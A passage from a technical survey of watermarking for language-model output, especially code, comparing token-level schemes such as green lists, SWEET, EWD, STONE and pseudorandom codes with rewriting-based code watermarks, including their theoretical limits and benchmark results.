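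Extra rounds give the detector more values per token, and Dathathri and colleagues usually use 30. But each round uses up some of the entropy, because the candidates that survive it are more alike than those that entered it, so later rounds leave a weaker mark. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this happens with every layered watermark that preserves the distribution. It also finds that weakening each layer can improve detection overall, because it leaves more entropy for later layers.

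With two candidates in each match, the tournament leaves the model's distribution unchanged on average over all seeds. Matches with more than two candidates leave a stronger mark but distort the distribution. For any single seed, the choice is still skewed towards certain tokens, and the same skew returns whenever the same four-token context does. Dathathri and colleagues therefore leave a token unmarked if its context has already appeared. This keeps the probability of any single response the same, though different responses to the same prompt become somewhat less varied.

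### The shortest text that can carry a mark

Better engineering can improve these schemes only so far. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, worked out the lowest miss rate that any watermark can achieve if it preserves the distribution and wrongly flags independent text at most a share α of the time. If ρ(x) is the probability that the model writes the complete output x, the lowest possible miss rate is

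Σ (ρ(x) − α), summed over the outputs with ρ(x) > α

Someone without the key might also write x, so the detector can flag x in at most a share α of cases. However often the model writes x, the probability that it writes x and the detector flags it is at most α. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (2026) derives a formula of the same form.

The opposite-signs function in the previous section had three possible bodies, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. At a false positive rate of 1%, a watermark that doesn't change these probabilities misses at least 0.49 + 0.24 + 0.24, or 97%, of watermarked outputs. The minimum miss rate would be 99% if the model had only one possible body, and zero if it had 1,000 equally likely ones. A watermark that changes the probabilities can lower the miss rate by at most the amount of probability it moves, so moving 5% to other outputs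 lowers the rate by at most 5 percentage points.

Longer outputs are easier to watermark because each possible output is less likely. Suppose the model chooses every token from two options, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. Over 100 tokens, it has a 36.6% chance of choosing the likelier token every time, so even the best possible watermark misses 35.6% of texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Over 400 tokens, it misses under 1%.

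Existing schemes need much more text than this. A scheme by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir shows why. It assumes a model whose only tokens are 0 and 1. At each step, the key supplies a number u between 0 and 1, and the software writes a 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1. The detector adds ln(1/u) for every 1 in the text and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0. Unmarked text scores 1 per step on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Marked text averages 1 + h, where h is the model's entropy in nats.

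After n steps, the excess score is nh and the noise is √n, so z = h√n. A text needs z²/h² steps to reach a given z, the same inverse-square growth as in the green-list example. At odds of 99 to 1, h is 0.056, so an average marked text needs about 1,700 steps to reach even a 1% false positive threshold, and about 5,100 to reach a z of 4.

Huang and colleagues prove that the inverse square is not inevitable. If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution with entropy h, and β is the acceptable miss rate, the best watermark needs a number of tokens proportional to

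(ln(1/h) / h) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β))

Reducing h from 0.1 to 0.05 nats multiplies this length by about 2.6, while an inverse-square scheme would need four times as much text. The result also holds for a detector that does not have the model. The proof does not determine the constant, so the result gives only the rate of growth. It also assumes that tokens are independent, which fits code poorly because an early choice in a program often determines many later tokens.

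To test their theory, Huang and colleagues compared schemes on a watermarking benchmark with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They allowed false positives in under 2% of cases. The average number of tokens that each detector needed depended heavily on temperature:

| Scheme | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Aaronson | Impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
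| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | Impossible | Over half missed | Over half missed | 386 |
| Huang and colleagues | Impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

At temperature 0 the model always writes the same answer, so no scheme that preserves the distribution can mark it. The green list can, because it changes the answer. This may be acceptable for prose, but changed code may no longer run. The short lengths in the bottom row were measured on unedited text, with a detector that needs the model and the prompt. The other schemes need neither and can survive some editing.

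### Undetectable watermarks and pseudorandom codes

Someone who sends the same prompt many times may still discover a watermark that preserves the distribution on average. Christ, Gunn and Zamir set the stricter goal of keeping the mark undetectable even to someone who sends many prompts and chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers.

To reach this goal, their scheme begins with ordinary random sampling and tracks the empirical entropy of the text so far, which *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) defines as −log of the probability of what the model actually wrote. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 adds 10. Once the total passes a threshold, the scheme seeds its keyed numbers with the text so far. Two responses will almost never share such an unlikely opening, so they will almost never get the same numbers.

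Predictable output may end before it accumulates enough entropy for the watermark to begin. With a threshold of 128 bits, a 1,000-token GPU kernel with the 80 bits estimated in the previous section would usually finish unmarked. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) also reported that the scheme was untested in practice and probably too slow. The paper's tests for detecting other watermarks through black-box queries depend on low-entropy output, where repeated contexts reveal which tokens the key makes more likely.

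The scheme is also fragile because its detector needs a long stretch of unaltered text. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) point out in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that the watermark therefore cannot survive randomly replacing even a small fixed percentage of tokens.

Christ and Gunn's answer was the pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some of its bits have flipped, but this creates a pattern that anyone can look for. No efficient adversary can tell a pseudorandom code's encodings from random strings (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024, *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*), yet someone with the key can still decode them after errors.

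The secrecy of these codes depends on the assumption that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. The task in LPN is to find a hidden string of bits from clues, some of which are wrong. Each clue gives whether the sum of a random selection of the bits is odd or even. Nobody has found a fast way to do this for long strings or proved that none exists. Alrabiah and colleagues showed that, under a strong form of this assumption, pseudorandom codes can withstand an attacker who sees earlier codewords before choosing which bits to corrupt.

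The software marks a text by steering the model's choices towards the bits of a codeword, as far as it can without changing the distribution. For a model that writes only 0s and 1s, it uses the probability-shifting rule in the first section. When one of the two tokens has a probability of 99%, the output matches the codeword only 51% of the time, so the decoder must tolerate errors in 49% of the bits.

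Real models choose among far more than two tokens, so the direct solution is to write each token as a string of bits, about 17 for a vocabulary of 100,000. If a token has 1 bit of entropy, that entropy is spread over 17 positions, most of which are nearly certain. To keep the entropy per position from shrinking as the vocabulary grows, a constant fraction of the tokens needs entropy that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Christ and Gunn suggested a more compact encoding that puts most of the uncertainty into its first bit, but it requires knowing in advance roughly how often the model will use each token.

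Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra built a scheme that tolerates much heavier editing, including insertions and deletions chosen by an attacker. Its codewords use a large alphabet instead of bits, so each token needs even more entropy.

### One bit in a fraction of the tokens

Mazor and colleagues wanted a watermark that is undetectable, survives editing and works when most tokens have little entropy. Whatever the vocabulary size, their scheme requires only that, in a long enough stretch of the output, some constant fraction of tokens has at least one bit of empirical entropy, meaning that the model gave each of those tokens a probability of 1/2 or less.

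The scheme divides the output into blocks and gives each block a new codeword. Each block also has a secret function that assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 at random. To write the next token, the software does the following:

1. It draws two candidates independently from the model's distribution.
2. If the function gives them different bits, it writes the candidate whose bit matches the next bit of the codeword.
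3. If the function gives them the same bit, it writes either one at random.

Choosing between two candidates this way does not change the token distribution. If a token has probability D, both candidates are that token with probability D². Exactly one candidate is that token with probability 2D(1 − D), and the rule then picks it half the time, because the codeword's bits look like coin flips. The token's total probability of being chosen is D² + D(1 − D) = D.

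When the model writes a token with a probability of at most 1/2, the two candidates differ at least half the time, and the function gives differing candidates different bits half the time. The software can therefore choose the right bit in at least 1/4 of cases. The bit is right by chance in half of the remaining cases, so it is right at least 5/8 (62.5%) of the time overall. One SynthID-Text round achieves the same 62.5% with two equally likely tokens, because both methods choose between two draws.

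If a fraction δ of the tokens have one bit of entropy each and the rest have none, the share of wrong bits is about 1/2 − δ/8. (This δ is unrelated to the green-list bonus.) For δ = 0.1, the error rate is about 48.75%. In theory, a pseudorandom code can handle any fixed error rate below 50% if its blocks are long enough.

To check a text, the detector applies each block's function to every stretch of up to one block in length and tries to decode the result. One successful decoding is enough to detect the watermark. Mazor and colleagues use one function for a whole block because, with a new function for each token, one deletion would pair every later token with the wrong function. But with a single function, errors can cluster. If the model chooses between the same two tokens throughout a block, there is a 50% chance that the function gives both the same bit, which leaves the block unmarked.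 Code often reuses the same few tokens, so it may lose more blocks this way than prose would.

How much editing the watermark survives depends on what one is willing to assume:

| Editing | Share the watermark survives | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacements | Any share below half | LPN is hard even for algorithms with very long running times |
| Random replacements and deletions | Below half replaced, and any share short of all deleted | The same, and errors strike every token independently with equal probability |
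| Random replacements and deletions | The same | A stronger pseudorandom code, which nobody has built |
| Insertions and deletions chosen by an attacker | A small constant share | A newer conjecture about "permuted codes" |

In random replacement, the attacker picks the tokens to change at random, but may prepare a list of substitutes for each token beforehand. Swapping occasional words for synonyms fits this definition, but renaming a variable throughout a file does not, because it changes every occurrence of one name and nothing else.

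The assumption of independent, equally likely errors is the least convincing. Mazor and colleagues call it rather unrealistic, because the tokens in real text depend on each other and vary widely in entropy. Their example of a violation is the "emoji attack", in which a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. The emojis have no entropy, so every second token is a likely error. Code also alternates between forced and free tokens, even without an attack.

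The scheme in the last row of the table avoids that assumption, but it tolerates only a tiny share of edits. That share shrinks roughly with the fourth power of δ, so halving the number of one-bit tokens cuts it to about a sixteenth. These tokens must also make up a fixed fraction of a large part of the output, because an attacker could otherwise concentrate edits on the one stretch that has enough of them.

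With one bit of entropy per token, no watermark can survive an attacker who replaces half the tokens and chooses the replacements. Mazor and colleagues show this with a model that writes 2L tokens, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. An attacker who changes at most L of them can produce at least half of all possible sequences. With four tokens, for example, changing at most two gives 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 of the 16 sequences.

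If the watermark survived every such change, the detector would have to flag all of those sequences. It would then flag at least half of the sequences produced by real coin flips, which would make it useless. The attacker doesn't need the key, because they can replace the model's output with fresh coin flips. At least half the time, the new sequence differs from the output in no more than half the places, and it contains no trace of the watermark.

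### One bit and measured code

The average token in code has far less than one bit of entropy, between 0.08 and 0.23 bits in the GPU kernels that Redko and colleagues measured. Mazor and colleagues require only a constant fraction of tokens, not the average, to reach one bit. The average still limits that fraction, because empirical entropy is never negative and its average over many samples equals ordinary entropy. At most 8% of tokens can have one bit or more if the average is 0.08 bits, and at most 23% if it is 0.23 bits.

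Code can therefore meet the condition, but the watermark will be weak. In this scheme, the share of tokens that match the codeword exceeds 50% by a quarter of the chance that two draws of the same token differ. That chance is at most the entropy in nats, so at 0.08 bits per token the match rate is at most 51.4%. Even a detector that already had the codeword and only counted matches would need about 21,000 tokens to reach a z of 4. At 0.23 bits per token, it would need about 2,500. The real detector would need more tokens because it has to decode the codeword from the text and the proof requires many blocks.

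At ten tokens per line, 21,000 tokens is 2,100 lines of code, and 2,500 tokens is 250 lines. An agent fixing a bug often changes fewer than 20 lines.

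## Watermarks that choose which code tokens to mark

A green-list watermark works poorly in code partly because its detector counts every token, including the many for which there was only one plausible option. In 2023, Lee and colleagues addressed this with SWEET (Selective Watermarking via Entropy Thresholding), which leaves those tokens out of both marking and counting. Later schemes also mark tokens selectively, but they differ in how they identify tokens worth marking and in what the detector needs to find them again.

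### SWEET

SWEET adds an entropy test to the green-list method. Before each token, it computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and applies the green list only if the entropy is above a threshold.

To check a program, the detector runs the model over it, recomputes the entropy at every position, and computes the usual z-score from the tokens whose entropy is above the threshold.

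In the earlier example with one free token in five, this cuts the length needed for an average z of 4 from 625 tokens to 125. In general, if a share f of the tokens is free, the required length falls from 25/f² to 25/f.

The threshold can also be too high. Lee and colleagues prove that ignoring tokens raises the guaranteed z-score only if the detector doesn't ignore too many. In the 625-token text, it could discard up to 96% of the tokens and still reach a z-score of 4, provided that the remaining 25 were all free. Discarding more than that would remove evidence. As the threshold rose from zero in their experiments, detection improved and then declined, while the share of working programs rose towards the level for unmarked code.

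Leaving forced tokens unmarked also protects the code. In one test problem, the model's first choice after `return` was `sum`, which was correct. But `sum` happened to be red and `mean` green, so the plain method made the model write `mean`, and the program failed.

Lee and colleagues tested SWEET with StarCoder, an open coding model from 2023, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They looked for the settings with the best detection that cost roughly a tenth of the model's pass@1 or less:

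| | Pass@1 | AUROC | True positive rate, false positives under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 33.4% | – | – |
| Green list | 29.6% | 0.822 | 40.2% |
| SWEET | 32.6% | 0.943 | 83.5% |

The gap widened when the AUROC had to be at least 0.9. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, the green list then cut pass@1 from 26.3% to 8.6%, and SWEET cut it to 18.8%.

These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the model was weak and the programs were very short. Human solutions in the three main test sets averaged 57 tokens. On ClassEval, where the task is to write a whole Python class and solutions average 352 tokens, SWEET reached an AUROC of 0.980 and the green list reached 0.939. For that test, Lee and colleagues used a version of StarCoder tuned to follow instructions. Its output had much lower entropy, so they had to search for entropy thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2 instead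 of between 0.3 and 1.2. They also tried values of δ up to 20, which almost completely prevents the model from choosing red tokens wherever the watermark is applied.

### Weighting tokens by entropy

A threshold treats a token just above it like one with far more entropy, and ignores a token just below it completely. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, replaced the cut-off with weights. In their method, EWD, a token's weight W is its spike entropy minus the lowest possible value, so a certain token has a weight of 0. If g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, the score is

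z = Σ W_i (g_i − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ W_i²)

Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and a program has 25 tokens that are green 90% of the time and 100 that are green 60% of the time. Counting all the tokens equally gives an average z-score of 3.6, and counting only the first 25 gives 4. Weighting each token by how far its chance of being green exceeds 50% gives 4.5, with each of the first 25 counting four times as much as each of the other 100. These are the best possible weights, and EWD uses entropy to approximate them.

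EWD changes only the detector. Lu and colleagues marked StarCoder's programs with the ordinary green list and ran three detectors on the same code. With false positives held to 1%, the detectors caught these shares of marked programs:

| Detector | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 33.1% | 11.5% |
| SWEET's | 45.5% | 40.9% |
| EWD | 46.6% | 56.7% |

Since the marking is unchanged, EWD does nothing to stop the green list from damaging the code.

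Both entropy-based detectors also depend on the prompt, because without the task the entropies they compute no longer match those at the time of writing. When Lu and colleagues replaced the original MBPP prompts with one generic request for a solution, the F1 score fell from 0.830 to 0.600 for EWD and from 0.765 to 0.580 for SWEET's detector. (F1 combines the share of marked programs that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) The plain detector, which doesn't use the prompt, scored 0.498, so EWD lost about 70% of its advantage over it.

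### Predicting entropy without the original model

SWEET and EWD also need a language model at detection time. A company that wants outsiders to check code would have to give them its model or run every check itself. A smaller model from the same family can replace the original for detection. Lee and colleagues marked code with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and detected the watermark with the 7-billion-parameter version, with little loss in detection performance.

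In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to predict whether the next token's entropy is above or below a threshold. Their software converts the text so far into the tokens of a small embedding model, which turns it into a list of numbers. A simple neural network then makes the prediction from those numbers. They found that predicting the exact entropy was hard, but SWEET's approach needs only a yes-or-no answer.

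The detector has 130 million parameters, compared with 15.5 billion for StarCoder. On HumanEval its AUROC was 0.941, compared with 0.944 for SWEET using the full model and 0.925 for SWEET using a 1-billion-parameter StarCoder. On MBPP it scored 0.892, below SWEET at 0.901 and EWD at 0.930. Gu and colleagues trained the classifier on MBPP, so HumanEval is the fairer test.

Invisible Entropy also chooses a threshold for each text. It lowers the threshold in steps from a high starting value, tracking the share of marked tokens and the number of green ones. Gu and colleagues argue that this leaves the false positive rate unchanged because z has the same distribution in human text at every threshold. That is true of a threshold fixed in advance, but a detector that picks its threshold after counting the green tokens can pick one that happens to give a high z. Its false positive rate therefore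 has to be measured on human code, not calculated from the formula.

### Uncertain tokens and safe tokens

SWEET relies on high-entropy positions being safe to change. Kim, Park and Han (2025) dispute this in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*. Using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model, they found that Python keywords such as `if` and `return` had the highest average entropy of any token category. Their method, STONE, sorts tokens by grammatical role. It aims to leave keywords, white space, type names, delimiters and operators unmarked and to mark everything else, mostly names, literal values and comments.

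Before each token, STONE draws a trial token from the model's ordinary probabilities. If the trial token is syntax, STONE draws the real token from the same probabilities; otherwise, it applies the green list before drawing. The green-list draw can still produce a keyword, and it favours green ones, so the watermark can affect syntax too. The detector counts only non-syntax tokens.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which add many more tests to the original problems:

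| | MBPP+ pass@1 | MBPP+ AUROC | HumanEval+ pass@1 | HumanEval+ AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 57.1% | – | 59.5% | – |
| Green list | 49.9% | 0.831 | 57.3% | 0.523 |
| EWD | 49.9% | 0.965 | 57.3% | 0.730 |
| SWEET | 50.2% | 0.867 | 57.4% | 0.710 |
| STONE | 57.1% | 0.982 | 58.7% | 0.777 |

STONE did best in both, but keywords are probably not the reason. By the researchers' count, syntax made up 12.6% of the tokens SWEET selected on HumanEval+, and keywords made up 9.44% of that syntax, or about one selected token in 80. Most of the other syntax tokens were delimiters and white space, where a wrong choice can break a program because Python needs its colons and indentation. But STONE would also mark about seven-eighths of the tokens SWEET selected.

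A token's grammatical role doesn't guarantee that it is safe to mark either. The `sum` that became `mean` is a name, so STONE would apply the green list there however certain the model was. The model can also be uncertain about a keyword because several are correct, as when a function could continue with either `for` or `while`. STONE also counts forced names, such as later uses of a variable, which add the same noise that SWEET was designed to remove.

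*Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* used a smaller Qwen model and found higher average entropy in names and literals than in syntax. This result and the entropy measurements above can both hold, though they seem to conflict, because the study grouped keywords with operators and delimiters, which are usually predictable.

The same study tested STONE and SWEET at many watermark strengths and averaged each method's F1 over a shared range of pass@1. STONE (0.666 to 0.686) scored below SWEET (0.719 to 0.784) in all 12 Python tests. According to the study, F1 was measured at a 1% false positive rate, where a useless detector would score about 0.02. Yet no method in its tables scores below 0.666, even after attacks on the code. A detector that flags everything scores 0.667 when half the programs are marked, so the methods with the lowest scores may not be detecting the watermark.

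*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) compares its own scheme with STONE on HumanEval+, using STONE's official code. STONE's AUROC was 0.869, but it caught only 42.8% of marked programs when the false positive rate was held to 1%.

The evidence suggests that entropy indicates where a mark will be detectable, while a token's grammatical role roughly indicates how much harm a wrong token would do. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* proposes a scheme called GDW that adds no bias to tokens the language's grammar forbids at that point. It gives names and literals twice the bias of syntax and twice the weight in detection. GDW beat six other methods in every test and slowed generation by about 14%. As in most of these comparisons, the people who ran the test also developed the winning method.

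SWEET beat the plain green list in five of the six Python tests with ordinary sampling, but lost in all six with beam search, which keeps several partial programs at once and picks the one with the best total score. Beam search can drop a partial program when a green token leads to unlikely code, which may be why it helps the plain method so much.

### Cue lists and learned choices

In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) detect the watermark without running any model. They first record which tokens follow which in a large collection of code. Tokens with many different successors go on a secret cue list, and the software marks only the token after a cue. The detector needs the key and the list. A cue is a crude guide to how predictable the next token is, because it ignores all earlier context.

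Their most useful result concerns what earlier detectors had been detecting. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3b, a small open model, they measured the share of marked HumanEval answers that each method caught, first with the model's comments and explanations and then with the code alone:

| Method | Code with natural language | Code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 24.4% | 17.1% |
| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% |
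| EWD | 87.2% | 20.7% |
| Code Acrostic | 85.4% | 34.8% |

Most of the evidence was in the prose, which anyone can delete without affecting the program. An agent's explanation usually stays in the conversation and only the code reaches the project, so the right-hand column is closer to what a reviewer would have. Code Acrostic had the best result in that column, but it missed about two-thirds of the programs, and pass@1 fell from 53.1% to 51.2%.

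A different approach is to let a model learn where to put the marks. Guo and Cheng (2025), in *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models*, used syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure, to train a system to find parts that it can substitute. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking*, used reinforcement learning instead. In their system, CodeTracer, a watermark model with 118 million parameters reads a short window of recent text. It decides whether to mark the next token and, if so, which tokens are green. The code-writing model stays unchanged, and three rewards train the watermark model:

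- 1 if the finished program passes all its tests, and 0 otherwise;
- up to 1 for the z-score, with the full reward at a z of 4;
- 1 for each marked token that is green, and −1 for each that is red.

OpenCoder-1.5B-Instruct solved 65.4% of HumanEval attempts without a watermark. With CodeTracer, its pass@1 was 62.7% and the AUROC for detection was 0.777. The stronger of two SWEET settings had a pass@1 of 60.5% and an AUROC of 0.762, though Guo and colleagues had restricted SWEET to a short window too. Adding supervised training before the reinforcement learning raised CodeTracer's AUROC to 0.830 but lowered pass@1 to 60.8%. The watermark model also worked with an 8-billion-parameter OpenCoder without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.787 and almost no loss of pass@1.

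None of the three rewards involves human code, so the watermark model could earn the third by predicting the next token and making it green. Human programmers often write the predictable token too, so their code would then also look marked. Guo and colleagues' z-score relies on the assumption that unmarked tokens are green no more often than chance, which a learned green list doesn't guarantee. Their AUROC figures avoid this problem because they are based on comparisons with human solutions. In those comparisons, the mark is still hard to detect. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 32.3% of HumanEval programs marked by the first version and 46.3% of those marked by the second.

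### Low-entropy marks that preserve the distribution

Unlike the methods above, distortion-free watermarks preserve the model's probabilities when averaged over keys, but they leave an even weaker signal in code. Lee and colleagues tested one, EXP-EDIT, at the low temperature they used for StarCoder and got an AUROC of 0.489 on HumanEval, no better than guessing. At temperature 1, the AUROC rose to 0.733, but pass@1 dropped from 33.6% to 19.3%.

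Mao, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed STA-1, short for Sampling One Then Accepting, for low-entropy text. STA-1 draws a token from the model's ordinary distribution and accepts it if it is green. If the token is red, STA-1 draws once more and accepts the second token whatever its colour. Each token's probability, averaged over random green lists, equals its original probability.

For any given green list, STA-1 can at most double a token's probability. A green token with a 1% chance rises to about 2%, whereas the green-list method with a δ of 2 raises it to 7%. This limits both the damage to the code and the evidence available for detecting the watermark. With half the vocabulary green, the watermark is exactly as strong as one round of SynthID-Text's tournament.

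*HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) treats watermark design as an optimization problem. At each step, the key gives every token a score, and the software uses the key to choose a token so that the chosen token's score is as high as possible on average, without changing any token's overall probability. SimplexWater uses scores of 0 and 1, arranged so that any two tokens have different scores for about half the possible key values.

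With two equally likely tokens, this raises the chance of writing a token with a score of 1 to 75%, compared with 62.5% for STA-1. Reaching a z of 4 then takes 64 such tokens instead of 256. When one token is 99 times as likely as the other, the chances are 51% and 50.5%, and reaching the same z takes about 40,000 and 163,000 tokens.

HeavyWater draws its scores from a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few are extremely large. The software can choose an unlikely token only when its score is huge, which makes each rare choice much stronger evidence. The logarithmic scores in the scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir show how large this effect can be, since they need about 5,100 tokens at the same odds of 99 to 1.

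### Marking whole programs

Sequence-level methods mark a complete output instead of its tokens. In the simplest version, called rejection sampling, a keyed function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible program, and the software generates programs until it gets one assigned a 1.

The opposite-signs function had three equivalent bodies, and the chance that at least one of them gets a 1 is 7/8. If the software stops looking for alternatives when none does, 87.5% of marked functions have a 1, compared with half of unmarked ones. One function is weak evidence, but 29 independent functions of this kind give an average z of 4. Their bodies total about 290 tokens, most of them forced, but the forced tokens add no noise because the detector doesn't count tokens.

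Rejection sampling only returns programs the model could have written without the watermark, but it can make a rare one common. If the three good function bodies all get a 0 and a faulty fourth gets a 1, the software will keep drawing until the faulty one appears. Limiting the number of draws reduces this risk but also weakens the mark. Each extra draw also requires generating a full program.

A keyed function of the exact text is also fragile, because one edit scrambles the result. Earlier sequence-level methods for prose therefore divided up the space of meanings, so that a paraphrase would usually stay in the same region as the original. In constrained tasks, however, all the likely outputs mean nearly the same thing, so they tend to fall into one region, and the software must accept or reject them all. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained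 Generation Outputs* calls this region collapse. Its method, SeqMark, divides up the likely outputs instead, so that both the accepted and rejected regions contain good answers.

### Detectors and benchmarks

All the token-level detectors need the key and the tokenizer that the original model used. Some need much more:

| Method | Tokens it marks | What else the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | All | Nothing |
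| SWEET | Those above an entropy threshold | The model or a close relative, and preferably the prompt |
| EWD | All, but weighted by entropy when counting | The same as SWEET |
| Invisible Entropy | Those with high predicted entropy | A 130-million-parameter classifier |
| STONE | Mostly non-syntax | A list of syntax tokens |
| GDW | Grammatical ones, with names and literals marked more strongly | A list of token roles |
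| Code Acrostic | Those after a cue | The secret cue list |
| CodeTracer | Those a trained model selects | The 118-million-parameter watermark model |

An agent's prompt is harder to recover than a benchmark problem's. When an agent writes an edit, its context includes the files it has read, the results of its tool calls and its own earlier steps. The company that ran the agent might have a record of this context, but someone who has only the finished code would not. This difficulty favours the methods in the lower half of the table.

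The benchmarks are not much like agent work. Most ask for one short function from a written description, with no existing project to fit into. The models tested were small, and results have generally been worse with more capable ones. SWEET's AUROC on HumanEval problems was 0.943 with StarCoder, but between 0.69 and 0.76 in the later tests with DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder. The settings differed, so better models may explain only part of the drop.

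The test programs also had more entropy than some newer models' code. In Kim and colleagues' HumanEval+ test, 29% of tokens had entropy above 0.9. If that threshold is in nats, the average was at least 0.38 bits per token, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 bits in the GPU kernels that Redko and colleagues measured. At an average of 0.08 bits, no more than about 6% of tokens can exceed that threshold.

If 6% of tokens are free and the detector picks out exactly those, the earlier example needs about 420 tokens, instead of nearly 7,000, to reach an average z of 4. At ten tokens per line that is 42 lines, and many bug fixes are at most half that long.

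## Watermarks in names, layout and program structure

Many different programs can do the same job, even when a model is almost sure to produce one particular version. A tool that edits finished code can encode a message by selecting among these versions. The tool doesn't change how the model samples tokens, so it works on code from any model.

### Bits from equivalent programs

This Python function averages a list of numbers:

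```python
def average(values):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        total += v
        count += 1
    return total / count
```

Suppose the person who marks the code and the person who reads the mark agree on three choices:

| Choice | For a 0 | For a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the running sum | `total` | `acc` |
| First line of the body | Sets the sum to 0 | Sets the count to 0 |
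| Loop | `for` | `while`, with a position counter |

To embed 101, the tool renames `total` to `acc`, leaves the first two lines in order and replaces the loop. The reader recognises the sum by the line that adds `v` to it, so renaming it doesn't hide the order of the first two lines. Three two-way choices give eight versions of the function, or 3 bits. With 16 candidate names for the sum instead of two, the name alone would carry 4 bits.

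All eight versions give the same answer for a list, but the `while` version fails on a set because sets can't be indexed. Whether two versions are equivalent can therefore depend on the rest of the program, which isn't available to a tool that processes only one function.

### Rewriting by rule

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* uses fixed rules to encode bits in code. A variable's naming style carries 2 bits, because the tool can choose snake_case, camelCase, PascalCase or ALL_CAPS. The tool also uses eight pairs of equivalent forms, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, and each occurrence of either form carries 1 bit. One example encodes 4 bits. Renaming `num_val` to `NumVal` encodes 2 of them, and rewriting `num_val <= 1` as `1 >= NumVal` and `num_val % i == 0` as `0 == NumVal % i` encodes 1 each.

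The scheme spreads a 24-bit identifier over a whole file. Its shortest form adds 8 check bits, and a secret key assigns every usable place in the code to one of the 32 bits. If several places carry the same bit, the scheme takes the majority value, and the check bits help to resolve ties. Files averaging 42 lines had room for about 35 bits, and files averaging 94 lines had room for 66, enough to carry each of the 32 bits about twice.

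The researchers checked that marked files still parse but ran no unit tests, and some of the rules can change what a program does. For example, Python also uses `+` to join strings, so changing `a + b` to `b + a` can reorder text without causing a syntax error.

*CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rewrite code using a fixed list of rules. For each bit, the model applies a suitable rule to encode a 1 or leaves the code unchanged to encode a 0. To read the message, a model compares the marked code with the original, which the owner must keep. Owners can often recognise a copy from the original alone, so this mark is most useful for finding out which recipient's copy leaked.

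### Learned encoders

SrcMarker, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations*, introduced, learns which changes to make:

1. One neural network turns the function into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a 4-bit message.
2. From these numbers, two small networks choose a new variable name and a combination of structural changes. A filter removes invalid options, such as keywords used as names.
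3. Ordinary software makes the changes in the function's syntax tree and renames every occurrence of the variable.
4. To read the message, the first network processes the marked function and a decoder outputs four bits.

SrcMarker trains its encoder and decoder together, so the encoder learns to make changes the decoder can recognise. Training has to pass the decoder's errors back to the encoder, but the editing step between them has no gradient. SrcMarker therefore trains another network to predict how each edit will change the function's numerical representation, and passes the errors back through that network.

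Ten kinds of structural change give up to 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits. Most functions allow far fewer, since a function without a loop, for example, has no loop to change. The functions in one large Java collection had 18 usable combinations on average, or about 4 bits. Names can carry more. In principle, one name from SrcMarker's list of 61,639 could carry almost 16 bits, though few of those names would suit any given variable. SrcMarker recovered 74% of bits when it used only structure, 91% when it used only names, and 97% when it used both.

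*Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar design to Python. Its system, RoSeMary, builds on CodeT5, a model already trained on millions of pieces of code, and adds a cryptographic proof that lets an owner show the mark is present without revealing it.

Four bits are weak evidence, because a random reading matches the right message 6.25% of the time. RoSeMary's measured false positive rate was 5% to 6%. Eight bits could reduce chance matches to 1 in 256, but RoSeMary read longer messages less reliably. On one benchmark, its true positive rate fell from 99% to 73% and its false positive rate rose from 7% to 13%. A detector that tolerated two wrong bits out of eight would wrongly flag about 14% of random readings.

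Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoCoMark*, trained SrcMarker, RoSeMary and their own encoder on the same Python functions with messages of different lengths. If a detector reads n random bits with average accuracy a, it learns at least n(1 − H(a)) bits of the message, where H(a) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities a and 1 − a. The table gives the accuracy, with this minimum in brackets:

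| Bits embedded | SrcMarker | RoSeMary | RoCoMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.8% (1.7) | 99.2% (1.9) | 98.8% (1.8) |
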